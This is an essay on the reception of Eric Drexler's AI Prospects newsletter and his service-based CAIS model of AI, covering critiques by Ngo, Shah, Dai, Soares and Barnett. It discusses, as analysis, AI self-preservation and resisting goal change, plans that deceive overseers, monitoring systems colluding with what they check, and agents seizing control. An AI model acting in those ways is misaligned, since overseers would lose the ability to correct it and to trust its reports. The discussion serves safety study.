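# Reception and criticism of Eric Drexler's AI Prospects and its service-based vision of AI

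## Drexler's model of AI as services, and the Substack built on it

*AI Prospects* is a Substack newsletter that the engineer Eric Drexler began in 2024. It is about how people could use extremely capable AI without losing control of it, and why such AI might give rival powers reason to cooperate. Its account of AI is based on a model Drexler published in 2019, in which advanced AI consists of many bounded services and does not need a single machine with its own aims. Most of the published criticism concerns that older model, and the main objection is that services might not be able to compete with unified agents. Few people have responded to the newsletter directly.

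Drexler first became known for nanotechnology. In a 1981 paper, he proposed that engineers could design proteins and use them to build machinery that positions molecules with atomic precision. He worked through the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT dissertation. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, chaired the dissertation committee, and around 1990 he told Drexler to write up their conversations about AI safety. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described what followed as "decades of procrastination on something important". He finally did the writing between 2016 and 2018, in a series of shared documents at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied the long-term prospects of civilisation. In the report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gathered the documents into some 200 pages and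 called the model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

### The unified agent

Drexler wanted to replace a picture of AI that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, Drexler's colleague in Oxford, examined the dangers at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the version that worried safety researchers most, the explosion happens inside one system that uses each improvement to improve itself further while pursuing some goal in the world. Such a system is a unified agent, meaning a single AI system that plans over the long term and acts across many domains to achieve its own open-ended goal. In 2019 Drexler called it an "AGI agent", where AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence".

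A unified agent is frightening because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Minsky gave Drexler the example of a machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess. More computing power makes for better chess, so the machine has a reason to turn every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery. By Bostrom's reasoning, it also has a reason to stay switched on and to stop anyone from changing its goal, since a machine that no longer aims to play chess well will not play it as well. The same means would serve a goal such as making money or curing disease, even though none of these goals includes power or survival.

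Drexler accepts this reasoning for agents with goals of indefinite scope. The dispute is over whether highly capable AI has to consist of such agents.

### From one service to general intelligence

A service, in Drexler's sense, is an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The definition concerns what a system does, not how it works inside, so a huge, opaque neural network can provide a service, and so can a collection of small programs. Some services are agents in the ordinary sense. A self-driving car, for example, perceives, plans and acts, but its task ends when it reaches the address the passenger gave it.

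Drexler's standard case is translation. To translate a chemistry textbook really well, a system should understand chemistry, and to translate a novel it should understand people. There is no obvious point at which further knowledge of the world stops being useful. Yet the system remains a function from text to text, which a programmer would write as

T : string → string.

A translation system takes in a text, produces a translation, and starts afresh with the next text. A system that knew more than any human and outperformed every human translator would be superintelligent at its task, but it would still have nothing to do between texts. Drexler had some evidence that broad knowledge can be combined with a narrow task. Google researchers had trained a single network on twelve language pairs, and it performed nearly as well as the best networks for single pairs. Sentences with the same meaning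 produced similar internal patterns whatever the language, so the network had learned something like meaning, although it only translated.

This is easier to accept once we distinguish learning from competence. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly, and experts intelligent because they solve hard problems. An expert who stopped forming new memories could still solve them. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system, freezing it, and distributing copies, which can do their work without changing themselves.

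Drexler argues that if advances in AI can gradually automate all human tasks, they can also gradually automate AI research, because its tasks are human tasks. By 2017 researchers had already used automated search to find better network architectures and training algorithms, although people still had to define what the search would cover. As such tools spread, better AI helps to produce better AI, with less human work in each round. This improvement is recursive, but no system has to improve itself. One system designs architectures, another tunes the training, a third tests the product, and the next version of any of them may come from a different system. Human research similarly advances without any researcher redesigning their own brain.

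Drexler thinks this loop could run very fast. Basic research needs little human intervention because it yields algorithms and components, which do not act on the world by themselves. But developing applications includes finding out what people want, and human guidance adds value there even when it takes time.

This does not yet amount to general intelligence, since a translation service cannot design an aircraft. Drexler gets to generality by treating the creation of new services as another service. A client describes a new task. Some services interpret the request and ask for clarification, others design, build and test a solution, and others monitor it in use and collect data for an upgrade. If the collection can do this for any task, it has no permanent gaps, even though each service may be limited. In Drexler's phrase, the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". The systems that build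 services are also products of such systems, a regress that Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite".

### Why services are supposed to stay in bounds

Drexler has two main arguments against the idea that a collection of services that can do anything is as dangerous as an agent that can do anything. One is about the individual service, and the other is about the collection.

The argument about the individual service starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Safety researchers usually cite it to warn that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that such a machine could also have a small one. Instrumental convergence needs a goal that reaches into the future, because seized resources take time to become useful. A system whose whole task is to translate one sentence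 has no later period in which to use them, and acquiring a data centre would only delay the translation.

Drexler argues that training should strengthen the effect, because developers who optimise a system for quality and cost will penalise computation that does not serve the task. He writes that well-optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The argument also applies to larger jobs, as long as they can be divided into tasks that each have an end. Drexler expects the familiar instrumental goals to appear in the system as a whole, much as they do in an economy, where firms accumulate resources and technology improves. An economy has no will of its own, though the people and organisations that use the services may well have one.

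The argument about the collection answers a view that Drexler often met in discussions of AI safety: if each part of a system is rational, the whole will behave like one rational agent. The usual standard of rationality comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy certain consistency conditions, then there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent prefers gamble A to gamble B exactly when

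E[u(A)] > E[u(B)],

where E stands for the expected value. This sounds like a recipe for a relentless maximiser, but the theorem does not say what u contains. A system that is indifferent between all outcomes meets the conditions. So does a system that acts only once, since it never has the chance to contradict itself. A service can therefore be perfectly rational in this sense and want nothing beyond its task.

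A group of rational agents also does not necessarily act like a single rational agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept silent. A single decision-maker who wanted both sentences to be short would never choose that outcome. Such conflicts can be useful among AI services. One system can propose plans while another looks for faults in them, and a person can question either system about the other. Treating the two systems as a single agent assumes that people don't have this option.

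A collection of services can still be unsafe. Drexler says that people could assemble services into a unified agent, that harmful agent-like behaviour could emerge from their interactions without anyone intending it, and that someone will probably build a unified agent unless others actively prevent it. But he considers unified agents optional, because people could have the full range of capabilities without them and would probably have those capabilities before anyone built one.

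### A drug trial

Medical research is a good test of Drexler's model because safety researchers had used it to illustrate the dangers of a single superintelligent system. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, had imagined such a system being told to cure cancer, and noted that the instruction alone would not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Drexler replied that nobody has reason to hand over medical research as one task, since it already consists of many jobs with different people responsible for them. The 2019 report does not follow a particular drug through development, but a trial based on its principles might run as follows.

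| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a drug | One proposes molecules, another predicts side effects, and a third looks for errors in both | Scientists choose a compound, and the sponsor sets a budget |
| Designing the trial | Several draft competing plans with costs and risks, and critics search them for flaws | Doctors and the sponsor choose a plan, and regulators and an ethics committee approve or reject it |
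| Recruiting patients | One finds candidates in medical records, and another explains the trial in plain language | Patients consent or refuse |
| Running the trial | One watches test results and pauses a patient's doses if a reading crosses a limit | Doctors set the limits beforehand, and a safety board decides whether the trial continues |
| Judging the results | Two analyse the data separately, and a third examines any disagreement | Regulators decide on approval, and doctors and patients on use |

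No service in the table has the goal of curing cancer. The planning service's task ends when it delivers a draft, and kidnapping someone would not help with that task. Machines act alone only where speed matters, as in pausing a dose, and only within limits that people set beforehand, without time pressure. Drexler makes the same distinction for war and finance. AI may have to control fast tactical moves, but people have time to make strategic choices, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also give them excellent options.

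An adviser might still manipulate the people who decide whether to follow its advice. Suppose p(a) is the chance that they adopt plan a, and V(a) is the expected benefit if they do. A service trained to maximise p(a) × V(a) can raise its score by playing down the risks, because that raises p(a). Drexler's proposal amounts to scoring the service on V(a) alone. Since p(a) then doesn't affect the score, the service gains nothing by being persuasive.

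### AI Prospects

Drexler returned to these ideas for a wider audience in the newsletter. In an early post, *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, emailed on 31 March 2024, Drexler (2024) argued that AI had removed the main obstacle to the molecular machinery of the 1981 paper. He told readers to take this as "a heads-up, not a key argument", because more ordinary advances in robotics and automation pointed in the same direction. The *AI Prospects* archive lists twelve posts between June 2024 and June 2025, on subjects from software verification to arms races. By January 2026 the series had twenty-seven articles, and Drexler had published a synthesis of them, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which he edited from a summary by Anthropic's model Claude.

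The claims about AI largely carry on from the 2019 report, while those about strategy go well beyond it. The main ones are these:

- Intelligence is a resource that people can apply and combine, and the habit of picturing "the AI" as a creature comes from biology.
- AI systems can reason about survival without having it as a basic drive, because developers select them for performing tasks.
- What AI chiefly adds is "implementation capacity", the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale.
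- People can direct superintelligent capabilities at large projects by giving planning, criticism, execution and monitoring to separate systems.
- An arrangement of that kind can yield trustworthy results even if nobody fully trusts the individual systems.
- AI will increasingly write software together with proofs that the software is correct.
- If total resources could grow a thousandfold, rivals have less to gain from a larger share and more to lose from a conflict that prevents the growth, which is the basis of what Drexler calls Paretotopia.
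- No country can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, so staking its existence on dominance is a bad bet.
- Rivals could verify agreed facts about each other's forces without giving up their other secrets, an approach known as structured transparency.
- With AI-enabled production they could also deploy defences quickly, and on a scale that would make attack pointless.
- Analysts should work out cooperative options now, before governments want them, so that the plans exist if a crisis changes official minds.

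## The objections of 2019 and Drexler's replies

The first detailed critics of Drexler's 2019 report already knew it well, as several safety researchers had argued with him about his drafts. The most systematic criticism was Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, published in January 2019.

Ngo accepted much of the model. He expected services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything. For instance, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as lawyers do. He disagreed with Drexler about what would happen next.

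His main objection is that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Strictly speaking, these are two trade-offs rather than a dilemma, so they leave room for a middle range where services are both safe enough and good enough. Whether that range exists depends on the reasons for each trade-off.

### Do powerful services stay bounded?

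Drexler defends powerful services by arguing that a system with a bounded task has no use for seized resources. Ngo challenged this in an online exchange with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarised Drexler's report. Ngo argued that if a service notices that extra resources would help with its task but leaves them alone, it isn't really maximising anything, and if it takes them, it doesn't sound safe. Shah answered that it would take them, but said the hope is that no service can seize resources and use them productively before its time runs out.

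That is a reasonable hope for a translator that takes a second per sentence, but it is less reassuring for a planner given an hour, because a time limit restricts a system less as the system gets faster.

Many researchers expected to reach general intelligence by training systems in large simulated worlds with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Ngo also worried that agents trained like this would learn to act in open-ended ways, and that calling them services would not make them bounded. Drexler had already argued that a system can pick up human-like skills by exploring without picking up human-like life goals. He also argued that even if such training did produce a dangerous agent, developers could use that agent to build compact systems that kept its ability to learn but lacked its goals.

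Shah thought Drexler had missed the case that worried people most, a system that keeps learning or planning while in use. Two years later he argued more sharply that an AI would not have to learn to take over the world through failed attempts, which people would notice. It could form a plan, study genetics if the plan called for a pandemic, and act once it was confident of success. This objection seriously weakens Drexler's argument that developers can separate learning from competence by freezing a trained system, since a frozen network with access to an external memory can still plan. But it doesn't show that training will produce a system with such plans.

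### Can people divide the work?

The other half of the dilemma depends on whether large tasks can be broken into parts. Ngo gave the writing of his own post as a counterexample. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He could not see how one service could do the understanding while another did the writing.

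Ngo objected to the requirement that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does, though not to modules themselves. The alternative is end-to-end training, where one system is trained on a whole task instead of being assembled from parts whose roles people have specified. This was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks, and Ngo explained that people aren't smart enough to know what the best internal structures look like. But Drexler can't drop the requirement, because if a "service" could be any module that does useful computation, each lobe of the human brain would be a service, and the whole brain would still be an agent.

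Drexler had asked in the report what it would mean to train a general system end to end. Witty conversation and skilful driving have different inputs, outputs and standards of success, so a general system would have to be trained towards many different goals. Training skills separately can also make each one more robust. For example, children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system that learned only from roads might not expect it, but a broader model of human behaviour would include what children do on playgrounds.

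His most striking evidence was a translation system in which a managing network passed fragments of sentences to a few "experts" chosen from thousands of small networks. The experts developed their specialities in training, and the design allowed a thousandfold increase in the size of the model. This is good evidence for the division of labour, but it supports Ngo's position at least as well as Drexler's. The system found its own divisions, which Drexler himself called "peculiar", and even a fully modular system can consist of modules whose jobs nobody understands.

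Ngo also argued that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, and that if many services turned out to need the same faculties, merging the services would be more efficient. A merged system that could pick up new tasks as quickly as people can would be better still, and Ngo thought it would be the kind of general system that safety researchers usually worry about.

The last step needs more support, because services that need the same faculties can share a component while each keeps its own task. One commenter on Shah's summary gave the example of a language-modelling service that supports a translator, a keyboard's auto-correction and several text classifiers, all of which send their errors back to improve it. Shah broadly agreed that such mixtures were possible, but he warned that the shared representation would become harder for people to interpret. Merging may therefore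 make the system harder to understand even if it never produces an open-ended goal.

Ngo also argued from precedent. The only known general intelligence belongs to a species whose individuals pursue open-ended goals, and AI research, like evolution, relies on semi-random search and a lot of computation. Shah thought the history of technology was a better guide. Ngo replied that no past technology could do every human task, either as one agent or as a collection of services. Shah called this "reference class tennis", and neither changed their mind. A different commenter made the more useful point that the result of a search depends on what it selects for. Evolution selected for reproduction, while AI developers select for programs that make money or impress their colleagues. Such programs could be agents, but the analogy with evolution gives little reason to assume so.

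### The overseer and the chief executive

Even if every service is bounded, something still has to combine them for new tasks, and Ngo thought this overseer would bring the danger back. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and it might have to work over arbitrarily long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue it.

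Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, and Shah said he would make the same argument. That brought them back to whether tasks decompose, which they agreed was the crux. Shah compared Drexler's model to iterated amplification, a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano in which an AI answers a hard question by repeatedly splitting it into smaller ones until a basic system can answer them. Shah read Drexler as predicting that the whole AI industry would do something similar without anyone planning it. Ngo suspected that his objection also applied to amplification, though less strongly, because its many layers can include divisions that no human understands.

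A bounded overseer may not be enough, however, as the computer engineer Wei Dai argued in a separate exchange with Shah. Shah had proposed a simple design in which one service thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and another carries out the next step of a plan in progress. Both services are bounded, and Shah said that the combination would not seek the usual instrumental goals. Dai asked why, if someone requested a plan to cure cancer, the time limit would stop the planner from producing one that deceived people who might interfere, or one that killed everybody.

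Shah conceded that he had "definitely said the wrong thing". The plan would contain dangerous subgoals even though the service that wrote it had none. He still thought this was an easier problem, since people can read a plan before anyone acts on it. But Drexler emphasises a different source of safety. A translator's influence mostly ends with the text, whereas an hour of planning can have consequences for decades. Safety here depends on people inspecting the plans, and Dai was imagining someone who had removed that inspection to move faster.

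Businesses might hand their decisions to a single AI system for ordinary commercial reasons. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy that one AI recommends or on the way another AI implements it. The company would then have no reason to keep the executive. It would merge its narrow systems into one that makes the decisions, and might well tell that system to "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

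The disagreement is over how likely leaders are to hand control to AI. In the report, Drexler argued that they would keep strategic decisions because they lose little by doing so. He said that even a leader in a hurry could make a gut choice from the options AI suggests, and that handing over control would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. Shah also expected people to keep the important decisions, much as he followed Google Maps almost everywhere but checked that it wasn't sending him down a closed road.

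Ngo replied that an executive in that position does little more than stand ready to stop the AI. He argued that the AI does the work of today's chief executives, while the human's role is closer to that of a board of directors. Shah answered that people have considerable control over today's chief executives, at least compared with a hypothetical superintelligence that pursues one goal forever.

Drexler wrote that leaders would keep their authority unless more powerful people lost trust in them and forced them out. In a company, those people are the board and the shareholders, who would gain by replacing an expensive executive who adds nothing. Neither he nor Ngo mentioned this weakness in his argument. Ngo's argument is weaker at its final step, because removing the executive does not by itself give the AI an unlimited goal. Somebody has to choose that goal and could choose a narrower one.

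### Shah's forecast and Drexler's emails

Shah thought Drexler was right about the near future but wrong about what would follow. He agreed that services would come first, because structured systems are available sooner and need less computation. But in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had overtaken structured ones, and robotics seemed to be going the same way. He expected this pattern to continue, with end-to-end systems overtaking services too.

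He later stated the forecast more carefully. Suppose that R stands for the available computation, data and model capacity, and R\*(d) for the level at which end-to-end training wins on a task of difficulty d. Harder tasks have a higher threshold, so integrated systems take over a task once

R > R\*(d).

At any moment, then, structured systems perform the most complex tasks that AI can manage. As R grows, integrated systems take over those tasks, and structured systems are used for harder ones. Shah expected this pattern to hold until AI was slightly beyond human level, and made no prediction after that. The threshold applies only to situations like those in training, and he granted that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar ones.

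Drexler answered by email, and Shah published parts of the exchange with his permission. Drexler wrote that unified agents seem simpler and more flexible than services because of an illusion that comes from "hiding mechanism in a conceptually opaque box". He argued that an agent must combine its abilities through some mechanism, and that developers could use the same mechanism to combine services. For example, services could exchange information in numerical codes that people can't read, and developers could train them together on common tasks. He also expected most abilities to need few direct links to each other, as knowing ancient Greek does little to help someone plan organic syntheses.

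The point about the box is good because an agent doesn't get its flexibility automatically. But it addresses Ngo's worry about competitiveness by giving up some safety. Shah replied that as developers integrate services more closely, the whole system becomes more opaque, and it gets harder to know what information a given service has or to notice when it misbehaves. Drexler had presented clear boundaries between services as a safeguard, so services that compete by blurring those boundaries weaken it, which is the other half of Ngo's dilemma.

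The claim about few links is easier to test. One commenter suggested training two networks on different tasks, connecting their inner layers, and measuring how much each came to rely on the other. Shah thought tasks look separate mainly because human minds are limited, but admitted he didn't know how to argue for this.

The most useful result of the emails was that Shah split the dispute into two questions. The first was whether advanced AI would be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque. The second was whether an integrated AI would pursue long-term goals. He and Drexler disagreed about modularity, but he wasn't sure they disagreed about goals, because he found it plausible that even an opaque, integrated system would specialise in bounded tasks and never search widely for long-term plans. His remaining worry was that training might produce a system containing an optimising process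 whose aims differed from those of its developers.

This division weakens several of Ngo's arguments. Undivided tasks and shared faculties are reasons to expect integrated systems, but it takes a further argument to show that an integrated system would be an agent with an open-ended goal. Language models soon gave both sides new evidence. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model "fits today's reality quite well".

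The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) brought the debate to a wider audience that August with *Book Review*. His doubts were mostly about goals. Planning a defence against nuclear attack calls for common sense, because there are few past cases to learn from. Drexler said a system with such general knowledge could still be a service, but Alexander wasn't sure. He wondered whether agents might be easier than services to "evolve" in simulated worlds. He also asked how far anyone can separate thinking from agency, since natural minds constantly decide where to look, what to read and whom to ask. He expected pressure to build agents eventually because they would be more effective, and wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

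Alexander came to no firm conclusion and made the model sound less radical than it is. He described full automation of AI research as a "weird idiosyncratic project" that nobody would choose first. In Drexler's report, full automation is the natural result of automating one research task after another, and his whole account of rapid progress depends on it.

### Time to prepare

Drexler's report includes a plan for defence in case someone does build a unified agent. Superintelligent services would first simulate contests between attackers and defenders, under assumptions that favour the attackers but with far greater resources for the defenders. Before a hostile agent appeared, people would deploy defences that had won by a wide margin, together with surveillance to detect dangerous capabilities.

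The report calls this "unopposed preparation", and Wei Dai asked where the time for it would come from. If superintelligent services arrive at time S, the first superintelligent agent arrives at time A, and the defences take a period D to build, the plan requires

A − S > D.

Drexler's arguments support the claim that services can come before agents, but they don't show that the gap between them is long enough. Dai saw no reason why someone couldn't connect services into an agent, or use them to design one, almost as soon as the services existed.

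Drexler had given two reasons for a delay. The first was that agents have "no compelling value", because services can do anything an agent can. Dai replied that the chance to take over the world before the defences are ready would be compelling enough for some people. Drexler's second reason was that agents require conceptual breakthroughs. But services may require breakthroughs too, and his report doesn't explain why those would come sooner. It also says that services would lower the barriers to building agents. If services can automate AI research, they can presumably help find the missing ideas.

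Shah tried to give a better reason, which was that existing training methods all produced systems that optimise over limited periods, and nobody knew how to train a system to plan over very long ones. He had an intuition that this problem was unusually hard, but couldn't say where the intuition came from. He agreed with Dai that the point was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

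Drexler could say that the gap doesn't matter, because an agent would be little more capable than the services around it. Shah thought this was Drexler's view. In that case, the defences would have to work from the first day against anyone with access to the same services, and there would be no unopposed period. Calling the period "unopposed" also assumes that rival governments would tolerate the preparations. Drexler sets that problem aside in the 2019 report but makes it a central subject of the Substack.

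Dai also worried that dangerous services might arrive before protective ones. Many dangerous services need only be good at solving technical problems, he argued, whereas many protective ones need general reasoning. Predicting how a new technology will disrupt society, for instance, requires reasoning about situations with few precedents. By the time AI could do this well, it might already have produced many of the technologies that people needed warning about. Shah suggested that developers could create services to look for such problems, but he couldn't really say how when Dai asked. He accepted Dai's narrower claim that crucial safety services might come late and that it would be hard to restrict the simpler services in the meantime.

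This is a serious objection to relying on services to solve the problems that services create, but it doesn't apply to every kind of protection. Drexler pointed out that some operating systems already came with mathematical proofs of security, and producing such proofs is a technical problem. Dai also suggested that unified agents might be the better choice, because research could perhaps make them safe, while services would be hard to secure. That comparison isn't quite fair, because Dai allowed for future research on agents but not on services. Ngo's post had originally ended by recommending work to make Drexler's model more likely, but after reading Dai's comment he withdrew this and called only for further study.

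### Which danger deserves the work?

Ngo's last claim, which he made less confidently, was that technical researchers should still concentrate on unified agents. He predicted that services would transform many industries without ever becoming fully general. He expected agents, developed through separate research, to overtake services eventually because agents would have a more efficient structure and would try harder to improve themselves.

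Shah replied that, given enough time, people could use services to control later agents, much as governments control most people now. Ngo said this would take very capable services and very good global coordination, and asked how likely Shah thought it was. Shah said "maybe something like 5%", but added that the number was completely made up. He meant the other 95% to reflect his uncertainty about which kind of world to prepare for, not hopelessness.

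Ngo had included some arithmetic with his question. Suppose that services are certain to arrive and carry a risk r of catastrophe, while agents are ten times as dangerous and arrive with probability p. Agents are then the larger threat if

10r × p > r,

or in other words if p is more than 10%. The calculation is correct, but both inputs are guesses, and the larger threat isn't always the better one to work on. Ngo's post had made the case for working on agents with another example, in which cutting a 50% risk by a tenth does more good than cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths. The first saves 5 percentage points and the second saves 4.5. If researchers could cut the larger risk by only 8%, they would save 4 points, and the answer would be reversed.

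Ngo allowed for this by making an exception in case work on services turned out to be much more tractable. Shah gave two reasons to put more effort into services anyway. First, by his count, only one person was working on Drexler's model, while tens or hundreds were working on agents. Second, if services come first, researchers will be able to use them to supervise or confine later agents, so work on services could also reduce the risk from agents.

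## Language models, agents and the Substack's answer, 2022–2026

In July 2022, Nate Soares criticized Drexler's model in a review of other researchers' plans for safe AI. He wrote parts of the review as dialogues with imagined versions of those researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. He told the imagined Drexler that splitting AI into services fails in one of two ways. Either the division loses "the heart of intelligence" and the services are too weak to matter, or one service is general enough to pose the whole alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what its developers intend.

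Ngo had posed a similar dilemma, but Soares described a more specific danger, which he called the "sharp left turn". He expected a system's abilities to start generalising rapidly across many fields at some point, and the good behaviour its developers had trained into it not to keep up. People might use services to protect the world before anyone built such a system, but Soares thought the undivided system would come first.

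Drexler's model avoids the first half of the dilemma because it limits a service's task and resources but not its intelligence. That makes the second half more pressing. In a later discussion of a related design, one researcher granted that one part would contain "enough AGI" but said people could check its output against formal specifications. Engineers can write such specifications for some software, but it is hard to see how they could write one for a plan to cure cancer.

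In 2023 AI was poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares also argued that year that these were more or less the same fact. Long projects keep running into obstacles, so a system that finishes one has to keep returning to its target. He called this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which implies nothing about feelings. He added that the system need not want what its developers trained it to pursue.

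Paul Christiano objected that wanting of this kind is too weak to support the usual fears. If a system pursues whatever target its user names, the user can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Suppose P(g, x) means that a system with the instruction g keeps steering towards the outcome x. Success at long tasks requires something like

for every g, P(g, g).

The fear is that

there is some G such that, for every g, P(g, G).

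The second system has a goal of its own, which it pursues whatever job people give it. The first formula does not imply the second. Another commenter pointed out that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop a person from tipping over the board.

The first formula isn't harmless either, since g might be "maximise shareholder value". Another participant observed that a language model with no goals can sit inside a program that repeatedly asks it for the next step towards a target and carries that step out. The combined system behaves as if the target were its own goal, much like the planner and executor that Shah and Dai had discussed.

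### One model, many services

By this time the leading AI systems no longer looked much like a collection of specialists. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler had missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. Barnett read the 2019 report as describing a future in which companies train a new model for each task, starting with the cheapest, so that automation spreads slowly through the economy. He acknowledged that Drexler might not have meant this, and Drexler had described one network that handled twelve language pairs.

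Barnett explained the difference with invented numbers. Suppose that it costs $1 trillion to automate each task separately. Alternatively, a company could spend $999 billion on a general model and $1 billion on adapting it to each task. For n tasks, the costs in billions of dollars are

separate models: 1,000n

one general model: 999 + n.

A specialized model and the general model cost the same for a single task. For a hundred tasks, separate models cost $100 trillion and the general model about $1.1 trillion. Once someone has paid for the general model, almost everything becomes cheap to automate at about the same time. Barnett noted that real progress would be smoother, because each model is somewhat more general than the last.

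Barnett still expected some specialisation, because smaller models cost less to run. A company could make a translation model much smaller before its work suffered, but an AI chief executive might need the full range of a general model's abilities. He expected that only a few firms could afford the general models, and that a flaw in one could spread to every service built on it. He thought being able to control AI through so few firms might roughly offset that risk.

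Shared flaws are a bigger problem for Drexler than for most people, because he relies on some AI systems to find faults in other systems' work. A critic derived from the same model as the planner may have the same blind spots. One commenter found that GPT-4 could recognise its own rule-breaking answers in a fresh session, but the commenter still recommended using a checker from a different developer.

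The main dispute in the comments was over Barnett's crediting Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. A commenter replied that GPT-4's many copies made this true only in a trivial sense, and that in the sense that mattered there were "only a handful" of AIs. The commenter argued that the copies had the same memories and mostly the same values, and saw no reason to expect factions among them. Barnett answered that GPT-4 did not plot or coordinate with its copies to achieve long-term goals, and was "just a bounded service". The commenter attributed this to business strategy and predicted that developers would turn such models into agents.

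The prediction was right, but it doesn't settle how many agents there are. Two copies of a model may share all their knowledge and have different jobs, as two graduates of the same course may work for rival firms. Sharing a model makes it easier for the copies to cooperate. Whether they act as one agent depends on whether they also share a goal that stays the same when their instructions change, and neither side had evidence about that.

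In his own retrospective that year, Drexler judged the abstract model favourably but also made concessions. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, and language models had shown that one general technology could provide many of them. He had also argued that a single general agent would need complicated machinery, which its supporters treated as a black box. He now wrote that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and he considered their development likely.

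Drexler kept his service-based view of AI but revised the role of specialisation in it. He argued that a general model can take on a focused role through further training or a prompt, so generality makes specialisation easier. He also noted that language models had gained broad knowledge of the world with little or no practice at acting in it, which made him less worried about training in simulated worlds. But he found it "far from reassuring" that they could play almost any human character, including one that planned to conquer the world.

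### What training selects for

Drexler developed his answer about goals in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, sent to *AI Prospects* subscribers on 21 November 2025. He starts by contrasting evolution with AI development. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an animal that dies before reproducing passes nothing on, so animals' mental abilities developed to serve survival and reproduction. AI developers select parameters, architectures, training methods and data by how well the resulting system does its tasks. Training keeps parameter settings that reduce errors, regardless of whether they would help the system survive.

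By default, Drexler argues, this process produces "responsive agency", where a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He compares it to how people bred domestic animals to be useful and pleasant. His main worry follows from this comparison. If developers select systems for pleasing people, the systems may become extremely good at giving people what they seem to want, at the expense of people's judgment and values. Social media companies have already done some of this damage with algorithms that maximise engagement.

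Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis applies to systems that act on final goals, and Drexler complains that many writers extend it to any sufficiently intelligent system. A language model can explain why a chess-playing machine would seek more computers without seeking any itself.

Drexler makes an exception for language models. They learn from the writing of people who fear death, seek power and make long-term plans, so they can reproduce this behaviour when the context prompts it. He thinks habits acquired by imitation are easier to change than an animal's drives. In a note he adds other sources of the same behaviour, including reinforcement learning, designs that preserve goals over time, and economic pressure. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers could make differently.

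This is a sensible distinction about where drives come from, but it is little help in judging how strong they are. A habit that a model picked up from human writing could still be hard to find and remove, and Drexler offers no measurements to show otherwise. His own account of evolution also allows for traits that arise as by-products of what selection favours. Training could produce by-products too, so the absence of survival from the training objective is weaker evidence against a survival drive than it first appears.

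The last step is what Drexler calls a structured agency architecture, a way to organise large projects. Some AI systems draft alternative plans and others criticise them. People then choose a plan or ask for changes. Other systems carry out parts of the plan with limited authority and resources, while still others monitor the results and report back. Drexler wants every one of these systems to be as intelligent as possible, so he doesn't need to defend the weak services in Soares's dilemma. Shah had replied to Dai that people can read a dangerous plan before anyone acts on it. The architecture improves on that reply because AI critics can point out what the readers would miss.

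Drexler adds that getting AI to accept correction "isn't a problem when the plans themselves include ongoing plan-revision". This dismisses the problem too quickly. A plan can guarantee people a chance to revise it, but they still need honest reports of what has happened so far, and the systems that provide those reports might collude with the ones they monitor. Drexler does say that the architecture reduces risk without eliminating it.

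### The revision of January 2026

On 24 January 2026 Drexler renamed the essay *The Resource Frame* and marked it as "substantially revised". Most of the argument about selection is the same, often word for word. The main differences are these:

| | November 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* | *The Resource Frame: What AI Doesn't Inherit From Evolution* |
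| The view Drexler opposes | "Biomorphic thinking" | The "creature frame", which treats AI as an organism-like being with drives |
| The view he proposes | No special name | The "resource frame", which treats AI as a pool of capabilities that people organise |
| Heading of the part on selection | "Why Everything Is Different" | "Why the Defaults Differ" |
| How drives might emerge without deliberate design | Through "some selective pressures" | Through "some deployment patterns" |
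| Statement of what he does and doesn't claim | A list of topics not covered | The same list, and a new part called "Boundary Markers" |

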